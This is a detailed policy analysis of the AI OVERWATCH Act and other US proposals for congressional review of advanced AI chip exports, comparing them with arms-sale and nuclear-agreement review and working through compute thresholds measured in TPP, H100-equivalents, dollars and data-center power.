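Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act is the main attempt to give Congress a role in reviewing chip exports. BIS would have to send two committees the file on each proposed sale of advanced AI chips to China and a few other adversaries, then wait at least 30 days before issuing the license. Lawmakers have rewritten the bill several times since December 2025, and the versions differ on whether Congress would get a quick way to block a sale or only advance notice of it.

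In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text. As reported, the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

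### How the bill changed

| Version | Strongest chips, such as Blackwell | Older advanced chips, such as the H200 | How Congress could block a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875, December 2025 | Review | Review | Resolution, with a guaranteed Senate vote |
| House committee version, January 2026 | Ban | Review | Resolution |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | Ban | Review | Ordinary legislation only |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Ban | Review | Resolution, with no guaranteed vote |
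| Defense bill, as reported in December 2026 | Ban for at least 18 months | Review | 30-day window, details not yet public |

H.R. 6875, which Mast introduced with six other Republicans, applied the same review to every advanced chip and copied the AECA's rules for a resolution of disapproval. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a tougher version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. According to Khawam, that version required BIS to deny every license for the strongest chips.

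In April Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 4456 with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties. The bill kept the ban and the 30-day wait but left out the resolution of disapproval. In June Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the House defense bill, restored the resolution, but without the special rules that speed a resolution through the Senate.

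The AECA's rules guaranteeing a vote matter more than the resolution itself, because Congress can pass a law against an export at any time, whatever the AI OVERWATCH Act provides. Without those rules, the chairman of the Banking Committee could hold a resolution about chips in committee, and 41 senators could block it by refusing to end debate. Mast's June version would therefore give Congress little more power over a sale than the Senate bill, which doesn't provide for a resolution.

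### The route through the defense bill

The White House objected to the idea of a review. David Sacks shared a social media post that described the bill as an assault on presidential authority, with the comment "Correct." Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports because Congress has passed laws allowing it.

Khawam also cites commercial satellites as a close precedent. In the defense act for fiscal year 1999, Congress, worried about technology reaching China, reclassified them as defense articles and moved their export licensing from Commerce to State. This made a dual-use product subject to the AECA, including its notices to Congress. American satellite makers later complained of losing sales to foreign competitors, and in the 2013 defense act Congress let the president move most satellites back to Commerce.

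Days before the January committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked Mast's bill in very similar words. Some called it a Democratic scheme, although all seven original sponsors were Republicans. The publication that traced the posts did not identify who paid for the campaign. Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed the bill, has not confirmed any connection to the campaign.

Supporters then chose the annual defense bill as the way to get the act into law. That approach had already failed for the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

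On July 14, 2026, Senator Jim Banks's office announced that he had won a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defense bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). A news story that his office reposted the next day, *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, was more cautious. It reported that the committee leaders' package of amendments was expected to include the act, along with bills on tracking chips and on chipmaking equipment, but that the fate of the Senate's defense bill was still unsettled. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

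Support grew in November, when senior members of both parties pressed for tighter controls after allegations involving Nvidia, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Scott had not signaled support for the chip bills before his agreement in December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 6, Banks's office released remarks in which he was still urging the Senate to pass the bills. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cited a survey in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent opposed them.

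### One sale, step by step

Nvidia's hypothetical sale of 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai would need review under both the Senate bill and Mast's amendment, which are nearly identical on these points. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800. Review starts at 4,800, or lower for efficient chips, and the ban starts at 21,000. Servers containing the chips would also count, but gaming cards would not, because both texts exclude products neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A weaker chip could still need review if its memory bandwidth were at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. Khawam thought this test might cover the H20, which probably falls below the processing limits.

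BIS would first handle the application much as it does now. If it wanted to approve the sale, it would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed license, showing the number of chips, the buyer and every condition. It would also have to certify that the sale met four tests:

- Enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer does not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly.
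- The sale will not harm the American defense industrial base, including the supply of chips to American buyers.
- It will not reduce the American lead in installed processing power, the certification discussed earlier.
- It will not harm national security.

A cloud company with thousands of customers would find it very hard to meet the test about the buyer. BIS would have to certify that the US government has no information indicating that the company has ever supported China's armed forces or security services. BIS could hardly certify that for Tencent, given the Pentagon's listing. If a country requires companies to help its security services, BIS would also have to explain how the license conditions deal with that requirement.

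Taken literally, these certifications would stop most sales to China before Congress had to vote. But an official who wanted a sale to go ahead could interpret them generously. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court challenges, so Congress would have to contest a weak certification itself. It could use the analysis that BIS must attach to each certification. The file must also assess how the sale would affect American market share in chips, models and cloud services, and supporters could use that assessment to argue for the sale.

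BIS could not issue the license for 30 days after the committees received the file, or for 60 days if it arrived between July 10 and September 7. The longer summer period addresses a weakness in the AECA, whose review period keeps running while Congress is away. A file sent just before Christmas would still lose much of its 30 days to the holidays. Nvidia would face this wait in addition to BIS's own review.

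The bigger problem for Congress is that chips can ship quickly. Under both H.R. 6875 and Mast's amendment, a resolution stops the license only if Congress enacts it within the 30 days, overriding a veto if necessary. The 1986 fight over Saudi missiles lasted until day 58. On that timetable, BIS could license the Shanghai sale on day 30, and Nvidia would have four weeks to ship H200s it already had in stock. Weapons often take years to build, so Congress has much longer to stop an arms delivery after the waiting period ends.

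### The ban, the freeze and the canceled licenses

For chips already on sale, the ban would mostly write current policy into law. Its limit of 21,000 is the same as in BIS's January rule, so Banks could say that his bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions". But BIS can change its own rule at any time, while the bills would bar it from changing their limits for at least two years.

Other provisions conflict with the administration's policy. Every existing license to send covered chips to buyers in countries of concern would end the day the bill became law. Most of the 879,868 chips in the approvals that Mast's committee disclosed have probably not shipped, so Nvidia and AMD could lose permission to sell several hundred thousand of them. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day, until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning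 the AI race. The bills set no deadline for that strategy, so the administration would largely decide how long the freeze lasted.

The ban would also cover most new chips, including many weaker than the H200. It would apply to any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 with a processing performance of at least 4,800, the level at which review begins. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits. Congress would review only older products, such as the H200, and a few chips that qualify through fast memory. It would therefore have less to review each year, and after several years the arms-style review would be close to a complete ban.

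Khawam would prefer that Congress review sales of the strongest chips as well, rather than ban them. A ban can outlast the reasons for it because repealing it takes new legislation, whereas a review lets each Congress judge sales under current conditions. A review also lets officials quietly withdraw a sale when they learn that Congress objects. But a president can push a sale through a review with the support of one third of one chamber, so members who think China should not have Blackwell chips under any president will want the ban.

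The 18-month ban that Faisal describes falls between these positions. If the president signed the defense bill in late December, the ban could end as early as June 2028, while Trump was still in office. Blackwell sales would then either go to Congress for review or return to BIS's ordinary process, depending on wording that leaders had not released.

### The exemption for American cloud companies

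The same bill would loosen controls on exports to partners. An American company that BIS designated as a "trusted United States person" could send advanced chips abroad without the usual licenses, as long as it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. The company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and limit ownership by companies from countries of concern to 10 percent. S. 4456 added a duty to check customers and excluded every arms-embargoed country from the exemption, while H.R. 6875 had excluded only six named adversaries. BIS would have to approve each designation in coordination with State, Defense and Energy. Defense and Energy have no such role in choosing buyers for the Emirati list.

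Much of this trade already needs no license, so the exemption would matter most in places such as Saudi Arabia. If BIS designated Microsoft as trusted, the company could fill a data center in Riyadh with Blackwell chips without applying for a license. Humain could not do so itself but could rent the capacity from Microsoft. The House committee could also lose information about such projects, because it can request license applications only if companies have to file them.

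### Where the bill departs from the AECA

| | Arms sales under the AECA | Chip sales under the AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Above set dollar values | Every license for a covered chip |
| Typical buyers | Partners | Companies from China and other adversaries |
| Senate committee | Foreign Relations | Banking |
| Analysis behind the decision | Mostly on request | In every file |
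| Emergency waiver | Yes | No |
| Private review before the notice | Tiered review, by custom | None established |
| Publication of the notice | Required | Not required |

Having no dollar threshold is a reasonable choice for sales to China. BYD's 4,000 chips would need the same notice as Tencent's 150,000, and exporters could not avoid notice by splitting an order. Inflation would not gradually change which sales Congress sees. If BIS's forecast of applications is right, the committees would get at most about two files a week. Their staff could read that many, but members could not contest each one on the floor.

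The lack of an emergency waiver is also easy to defend. Gulf states under attack may need missiles within days, but Khawam could think of no plausible emergency that would require selling advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran.

A more serious weakness of the AI OVERWATCH Act is that it has no private stage, where most of the bargaining over arms sales happens. The bill does not stop BIS from consulting the committees early, but Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to it would do so voluntarily. He also thinks that writing holds into law would be a mistake, because they work only when both sides want them to. Without a private stage, members might have to decide within 30 days about a buyer they had never heard of. The detailed file would help, but it would arrive after BIS had decided.

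Khawam also argues that notices bring national security decisions into public view. That is true of arms sales, but the chip bills don't require the notices to be published, and ECRA's confidentiality rules would presumably keep them private. Under Mast's amendment, a resolution against a sale could name the buyer and give the type and number of chips, so the public might learn of the sale only if a member introduced one.

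Mast's review differs from the AECA's most in the buyers it covers, because the arms embargo on China keeps Chinese purchases out of the AECA's review. The closest match in arms law to the chip ban is therefore section 40 of the AECA, which forbids arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism unless the president waives the ban and notifies Congress. Mast's review would cover sales to a rival that the administration has chosen to allow without treating the product as a weapon.

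This is reasonable because chip sales to China are more dangerous and Congress has no embargo to rely on. But the bill does not address members' concerns about the Gulf. Under every published version, G42 could keep buying Blackwell servers without notice to Congress. Covering the Emirates would require a trigger other than a license.

### Reviewing the country instead of each sale

Nuclear exports offer another model. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States must conclude an agreement with a country before American companies can sell it reactors or reactor fuel. These "123 agreements" normally contain nine guarantees, including that the buyer will use the technology peacefully, protect the material and not pass it on without American consent. If the buyer tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand its exports back.

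The president sends Congress each nuclear cooperation agreement with an assessment of the risk that it could help spread nuclear weapons. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session, not counting longer recesses, to consider it. The agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it, but an agreement that lacks any of the nine guarantees required by law needs a vote of approval. Once an agreement is in force, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses individual exports, and Congress does not normally review them.

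This has given Congress influence while the terms are still open. In 1985 it approved an agreement with China on condition that the president first certify several points about China's conduct on nuclear proliferation. No president did so until 1998, so American companies could not sell reactors there for more than 12 years. In their 2009 agreement, the Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb.

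A compute version would suit the Gulf better than an arms-style review, because the important decisions there concern whole countries. If such a law had existed in May 2025, the administration would have had to put the Emirati framework's security terms into a formal agreement and defend them before any chips moved. Congress could have asked why G42 was to receive a fifth of the chips. If the agreement had included the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, removing it would have required an amendment, which Congress could also have reviewed. Once the agreement was in place, exporters could have shipped individual orders without waiting for Congress.

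The model has drawbacks. Ninety days of continuous session can last half a year, and negotiations can take far longer. The United States spent more than a decade negotiating with Saudi Arabia over nuclear cooperation, largely because of enrichment. Requiring an agreement with every buyer's country would also disrupt trade with Germany and Japan, which currently need no license for AI chips. Congress could limit the requirement to riskier countries, but it would have to name them in the law or set criteria. If the requirement applied wherever BIS requires a license, BIS could avoid a review by dropping the license requirement.

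An agreement on chips would also have to expire much sooner. Nuclear agreements often last 30 years, which makes sense for reactors that can run for twice as long. A chip agreement of that length would cover products nobody has designed yet. One that expired after two or three years would let Congress reconsider the terms about once per chip generation and give the buyer a reason to keep its promises until the next vote.

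## Measuring the size of a compute transfer

Whether Congress reviewed individual chip sales or agreements with whole countries, the law would have to define a large transfer. The AECA uses the price of the order. A chip law could instead use the performance of each chip, the combined performance of an order, the buyer's total stock of chips, the data center's power supply, or the size of the AI model that the chips could train.

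### What the dollar thresholds would buy

Reuters' figure of about $1 billion for 35,000 Blackwell chips works out to roughly $28,600 each. At that price, it would not take many chips to reach the AECA's thresholds.

| AECA threshold | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| $14 million (major defense equipment, most countries) | 490 |
| $25 million (major defense equipment, NATO and five partners) | 875 |
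| $50 million (other defense articles, most countries) | 1,750 |
| $100 million (other defense articles, NATO and five partners) | 3,500 |

If Congress applied the AECA's categories to chips, the $14 million threshold would cover Blackwell sales to most countries, because Nvidia spent far more than $50 million developing the chip. An order for seven of Nvidia's 72-chip server racks would need a notice. The quota reported for the Emirates, 500,000 chips a year, was about a thousand times as large.

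Most of the notices would be for orders that raise no concern. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were for no more than about 1,700 advanced chips, and universities, medical institutions and research organizations placed many of them. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, 1,700 chips cost $43 million to $68 million. The AECA's lowest threshold is about a third of that cost or less, so it would also catch much smaller orders.

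Sellers can also change a price without changing the chips, for instance by charging less for hardware and more for support. A company that rents compute by the hour may never sign a contract large enough to require review.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS goes by the arithmetic a chip can do. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), has a simple formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

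MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The result for 32-bit numbers is only about 2,100, but BIS uses the highest figure. The H200 has the same processor and therefore the same TPP.

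BIS also calculates a chip's performance density by dividing its TPP by its area in square millimeters. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

The density limit stops a company from avoiding the rules by selling one powerful chip in pieces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, puts a chip in the most strictly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would stay in the same category. Nvidia would have to cut the design into ten to get below 1,600, and the buyer would then have to wire together ten times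 as many chips.

Officials can measure TPP precisely enough to single out a product. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 25 percent chip tariff of January 2026 applies to chips in two narrow TPP bands, 14,000 to 17,500 and 20,800 to 21,100, each with a corresponding range for memory bandwidth. The H200 falls in the lower band and AMD's MI325X in the upper one.

But a limit on each chip does not limit how many chips are exported. An exporter needs a license to send even one H200 to China but can send 100,000 Blackwells to Germany without one. BIS reasoned in the Diffusion Rule that Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips, whereas in most other countries the danger came from clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. A threshold for sales to partners therefore has to measure quantity.

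### Adding up an order

The total performance of an order is the TPP of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Dividing that by 15,800 converts it into H100-equivalents. A standard Blackwell chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 40,000, so it counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

Price is a poor measure of computing power. For example, $14 million buys 350 H100-equivalents if spent on H200s at $40,000 each, but about 1,225 if spent on Blackwells at $28,600 each.

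TPP's own weakness is that it ignores memory. A chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching data, so better memory makes it faster. Nvidia advertises the H200, which has better memory than the H100, as up to twice as fast at running large language models. Counting an order of H200s in H100-equivalents therefore understates its value to a company serving customers. The January rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act address this by adding limits on memory bandwidth. A threshold for orders could do the same, but it would be more complicated.

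### How many chips a training run needs

H100-equivalents make orders comparable, but they don't show how many chips are too many. One way to choose a number is to start from what the buyer could do with the chips. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of certain advanced models trained with 10^26 operations or more, that is, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The number of chips needed for a training run of that size is:

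chips = training operations ÷ (seconds × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and achieves 35 percent utilization. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it would average about 346 trillion, or 2.7 × 10^21 operations over the 90 days. The developer would need about 37,000 H100s, or just under 15,000 Blackwells. The Blackwells would cost about $420 million, 30 times the AECA's lowest threshold.

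The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. At 50 percent utilization the developer would need 26,000 H100s, and at 25 percent it would need 52,000. It could use half as many chips if it were willing to wait 180 days, or if it trained entirely with 8-bit numbers, because the H100 performs twice as many of those operations per second. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability.

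If officials could reset these assumptions for each sale, they could make almost any order look small. Congress could prevent this by writing the result into law as a quantity of TPP. For 37,000 H100s, that quantity would be about 585 million.

### How the approved sales compare

The table applies the same calculation to sales that the US government has approved or discussed. It counts each chip sold to China as one H100 and each Blackwell as 2.5.

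| Transfer | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^26 operations possible at once in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| BYD, approved | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| Microsoft in the Emirates, licensed | 19,000 | 0.5 |
| Baidu, approved | 43,000 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba, approved | 75,000 | 2 |
| G42, licensed in November 2025 | 87,500 | 2.4 |
| Humain, licensed in November 2025 | 87,500 | 2.4 |
| Tencent, approved | 150,000 | 4 |
| All chips approved for China by May 2026 | 880,000 | 24 |
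| Emirati framework, one year's reported quota | 1,250,000 | 34 |

A review threshold of 37,000 H100-equivalents would have covered all of these except the BYD and Microsoft sales. BYD would need more than two years to complete the run with its 4,000 chips. Nvidia's revenue suggests it sold 60,000 to 96,000 chips to China in one quarter, which would be enough for about two runs if a single company owned them all.

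The comparison leaves out the chips a buyer already has. If Baidu had 30,000 H100-equivalents in its data centers, 7,000 more would bring it to the threshold. The same 43,000 chips would have a different effect on a company that had none.

A training threshold also misses anyone who wants to use a model without training one. A ministry can download a model with published weights and run it on a few hundred chips for surveillance or targeting. A training threshold therefore suits sales to partner countries much better than sales to China.

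### The limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government already designed a full system of quantity limits in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required export licenses worldwide but exempted most buyers in 18 close allies and small orders almost everywhere else. China and other arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. For exports between these extremes, the rule set numerical limits measured in TPP.

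| Who the limit applied to | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

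The country limit covered the chips installed by the end of 2027, not sales in each year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve licenses until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterward. A government that promised to protect the chips could double its limit to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and licenses normally lasted a year, so companies could not easily reserve a share of the limit for chips they might never buy. BIS promised in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* to provide a public dashboard showing how much of its limit each country had used.

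Companies that met strict security standards could get their own limits, separate from the country's. BIS set these about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the largest models. The first limit, 40,000 H100-equivalents, is close to the 37,000 needed for the 10^26 run. BIS planned to raise it eightfold by 2027.

The limits for ordinary buyers were crude, with India and Iceland given the same one. They were also far below what the Trump administration later allowed. G42's single license for 35,000 Blackwells, or 87,500 H100-equivalents, was for more than the entire United Arab Emirates could have bought through ordinary licenses without a government agreement. The approvals for China totaled nearly 18 times the standard country limit.

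BIS never enforced any of this. The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, and two days before that deadline the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress 60 days and special procedures to disapprove a new rule. Congress can therefore already hold an expedited vote on a change in chip policy, though not on a sale, and the president can veto a disapproval.

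The November 2026 repeal ended the quantity limits, but Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept the provision extending American control over foreign-made advanced chips to every destination. BIS would need that control to enforce any new quantity limit on chips made in Taiwan.

### The 2026 draft

In early 2026 BIS considered another system based on quantity. According to an analysis by Fudan University, Bloomberg and other outlets reported on March 5 on a leaked draft in which the conditions would depend on how much computing power a company wanted to buy. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that the Commerce Department denied it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule.

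The lowest tier covered purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, a Blackwell-generation product, or the equivalent in other chips. The research firm TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that an exemption would require the chipmaker to monitor the chips after export and the buyer to run software that prevents the chips from being linked into large clusters. Companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might need assurances from their governments. Installations approaching 200,000 chips could face inspections by American officials.

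A thousand GB300s amount to at least 2,500 H100-equivalents, so the draft's smallest tier was bigger than the Diffusion Rule's allowance, but it came with more conditions. If the software condition worked, a buyer who split a purchase into 20 orders of 900 chips would still be unable to combine them for a large training run. It would not restrict uses that need only a small cluster.

The draft never became a rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a chip rule to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13. The dates and subject suggest that this was the leaked draft. After the withdrawal, no general limit applied to the size of chip purchases outside the arms-embargoed countries.

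### Data-center power

Power is harder to conceal than chips. A large data center needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and planners usually know about the project years before the servers arrive. At Just Security's ratio of 35,000 Blackwells to 100 megawatts, the 15,000 Blackwells needed for the 10^26 run would use about 43 megawatts.

Electricity supply is a useful measure of a site's capacity. The main problem is that it doesn't show who controls the chips. Humain's October expansion was 84 megawatts, enough for two such runs, but 50 megawatts were for an American customer. That left Humain with 34, which is less than one run requires.

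A site's power capacity doesn't prove that it holds AI chips. A data center full of ordinary processors also uses a lot of electricity, and developers announce many gigawatts that they never build. BIS has no authority over foreign power companies, though it could make exporters report the power capacity of the buildings they supply. Power is more useful as a check on other numbers. If a company reported 5,000 Blackwells in a building drawing 100 megawatts, officials would have reason to ask what else was inside.

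### Splitting orders

A buyer who wants 37,000 H200s at $28,600 each could avoid review under a $14 million per-order threshold by placing 76 orders. If the threshold were 37,000 H100-equivalents per order, two orders of 18,500 would be enough. Splitting the purchase would not help under a cumulative threshold on the buyer's total stock, because the orders would still add up to 37,000. A cumulative threshold would also remove much of the problem that Warren Davidson's arms-sale bill tries to solve with penalties.

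Buyers could still split their purchases among several companies. For each company that would own the chips, the Diffusion Rule added up small purchases from all suppliers. Ten apparently unrelated companies could still have received 1,700 H100-equivalents each in a year, and none of the 17,000 chips would have counted toward the country's limit. Buyers willing to set up shell companies could use the same method against any cumulative rule. Officials can make this harder by combining the purchases of all companies with the same ultimate parent, but they have to identify the parent.

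Annual limits also let a company build up a large stock over several years. A company could have used the small-purchase allowance three times and accumulated 5,100 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A limit on installed stock avoids this, but it needs a rule for chips that leave the stock. Under the Diffusion Rule, chips that a buyer lost, damaged, moved or resold would no longer have counted toward the country's limit. That makes sense for broken hardware, but unless BIS demanded proof, a smuggler could have reported diverted chips as lost to free up room under the limit for replacements.

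Renting creates a similar problem. The remote-access rule of November 2026 adds up the compute that a data center and any others operating with it as a single unit supply to Chinese-headquartered companies. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents by spreading those customers across connected buildings. But the rule counts each provider separately, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100-equivalents from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them reaching the threshold.

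The main drawback of a cumulative threshold is the record-keeping. An exporter knows the price of its own order but may not know what the buyer has purchased from others. For the small-purchase allowance, BIS planned to have buyers certify their totals for the year and exporters report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. In the 18 allied countries, where neither the exporter nor the buyer needed a license, exporters would still have had to send BIS a certification from any buyer whose total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. Congress could require the same kind of report for chips going to the Emirates or Germany without delaying shipments.

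### How many reviews each measure would produce

The number of notices depends on how many chips partner countries buy, and public estimates of that are rough. In Epoch AI's cluster data, about 10 percent of capacity is outside the United States and China. If the world's stock grew by 15 million H100-equivalents in a year and that share stayed the same, partner countries would add 1.5 million. Dividing 1.5 million by each threshold gives the largest number of notices that threshold could produce.

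| Threshold | Where the number comes from | How a buyer could stay below it | Most notices a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million per order | Invoice | Place smaller orders | 1,200 |
| $50 million per order | Invoice | Place smaller orders | 340 |
| TPP of each chip | Data sheet | Buy weaker chips | One for every order |
| 585 million TPP per order | Data sheet and chip count | Place two orders | 40 |
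| Each 585 million TPP added to a buyer's stock | Reports from all its suppliers | Hide who owns the chips | 40 |
| Each 42 megawatts of data-center capacity | Grid connection and site plans | Spread chips over several sites | 40 |

The dollar thresholds would produce fewer notices than this, because an order for $500 million of chips needs only one notice. The House and Senate committees could still expect several hundred a year, mostly about purchases too small to train a large model in a reasonable time. The 10^26 run would take more than seven years on $14 million of Blackwells.

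Forty notices a year would be much easier to examine. The actual number could be higher, since the Emirati quota alone would add 34 if G42 and the American cloud companies filled it. The number would also rise as data centers grew, unless Congress let the threshold rise too.

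## Keeping a performance threshold up to date

Any performance threshold Congress set would soon go out of date. Chips get faster, so ordinary products cross a limit that Congress meant for exceptional ones. Developers find better training methods, so a buyer can do more with chips that stay below the threshold. Chipmakers can also design products to fall just under it.

Faster chips are a reason to raise the threshold, so that it doesn't catch routine purchases, but it may also need to come down as training methods improve, because a buyer can then train the same model with a smaller purchase.

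### Faster chips, better methods

The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia began selling to gamers in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 at which review under the AI OVERWATCH Act would start. The bills exempt gaming cards, so it would not be reviewed.

Data-center chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations that needs $420 million of Blackwells today would need about $250 million of chips in two years. More companies could then afford to cross a fixed threshold, and Congress would get more notices.

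Better methods probably matter more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, to see how much ability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. They modeled ability as

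ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. Across the three families k averaged 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its training operations by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

That sixfold figure is uncertain, with a range from no gain to 50-fold a year, mostly because the Llama families give different values of k. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a much smaller gain by training small models with the published recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year combined. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the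 10^26 run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more as training runs grow, so small experiments may understate the gain for large developers.

The table applies each estimate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The costs also account for computing power getting cheaper.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Gain over two years | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run in two years | Cost of the chips |
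|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37,000 | $250 million |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 3.5-fold | 10,500 | $70 million |
| 3-fold (an earlier estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify*) | 9-fold | 4,100 | $28 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 36-fold | 1,000 | $7 million |

Under the sixfold estimate, the chips would cost half the AECA's lowest threshold, and a compute threshold of 37,000 H100-equivalents would be 36 times too high to cover the purchase. But the buyer would need to know the better methods, many of which companies keep secret.

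Some of this drift has already happened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, gives data about the training of models at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. A threshold that allowed just under 37,000 H100-equivalents would therefore let a buyer with Anthropic's methods and data train some of the year's leading models.

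The online post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since improved threefold, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but he is right that a compute threshold can remain useful for the most capable models after it has stopped working for slightly weaker ones.

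The yearly gain may also change over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined data on 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Gains on measures of what the models can do have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

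### Designing to the limit

Nvidia's H20 shows how a company can build a chip around a threshold. Mast's original bill, H.R. 6875, would require review of any chip that meets at least one of four tests, three based on processing and one on how fast data moves. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its area is 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2.9.

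| Test in H.R. 6875 | Limit | H20 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 | 2,368 | No |
| TPP and density | 2,400 and 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
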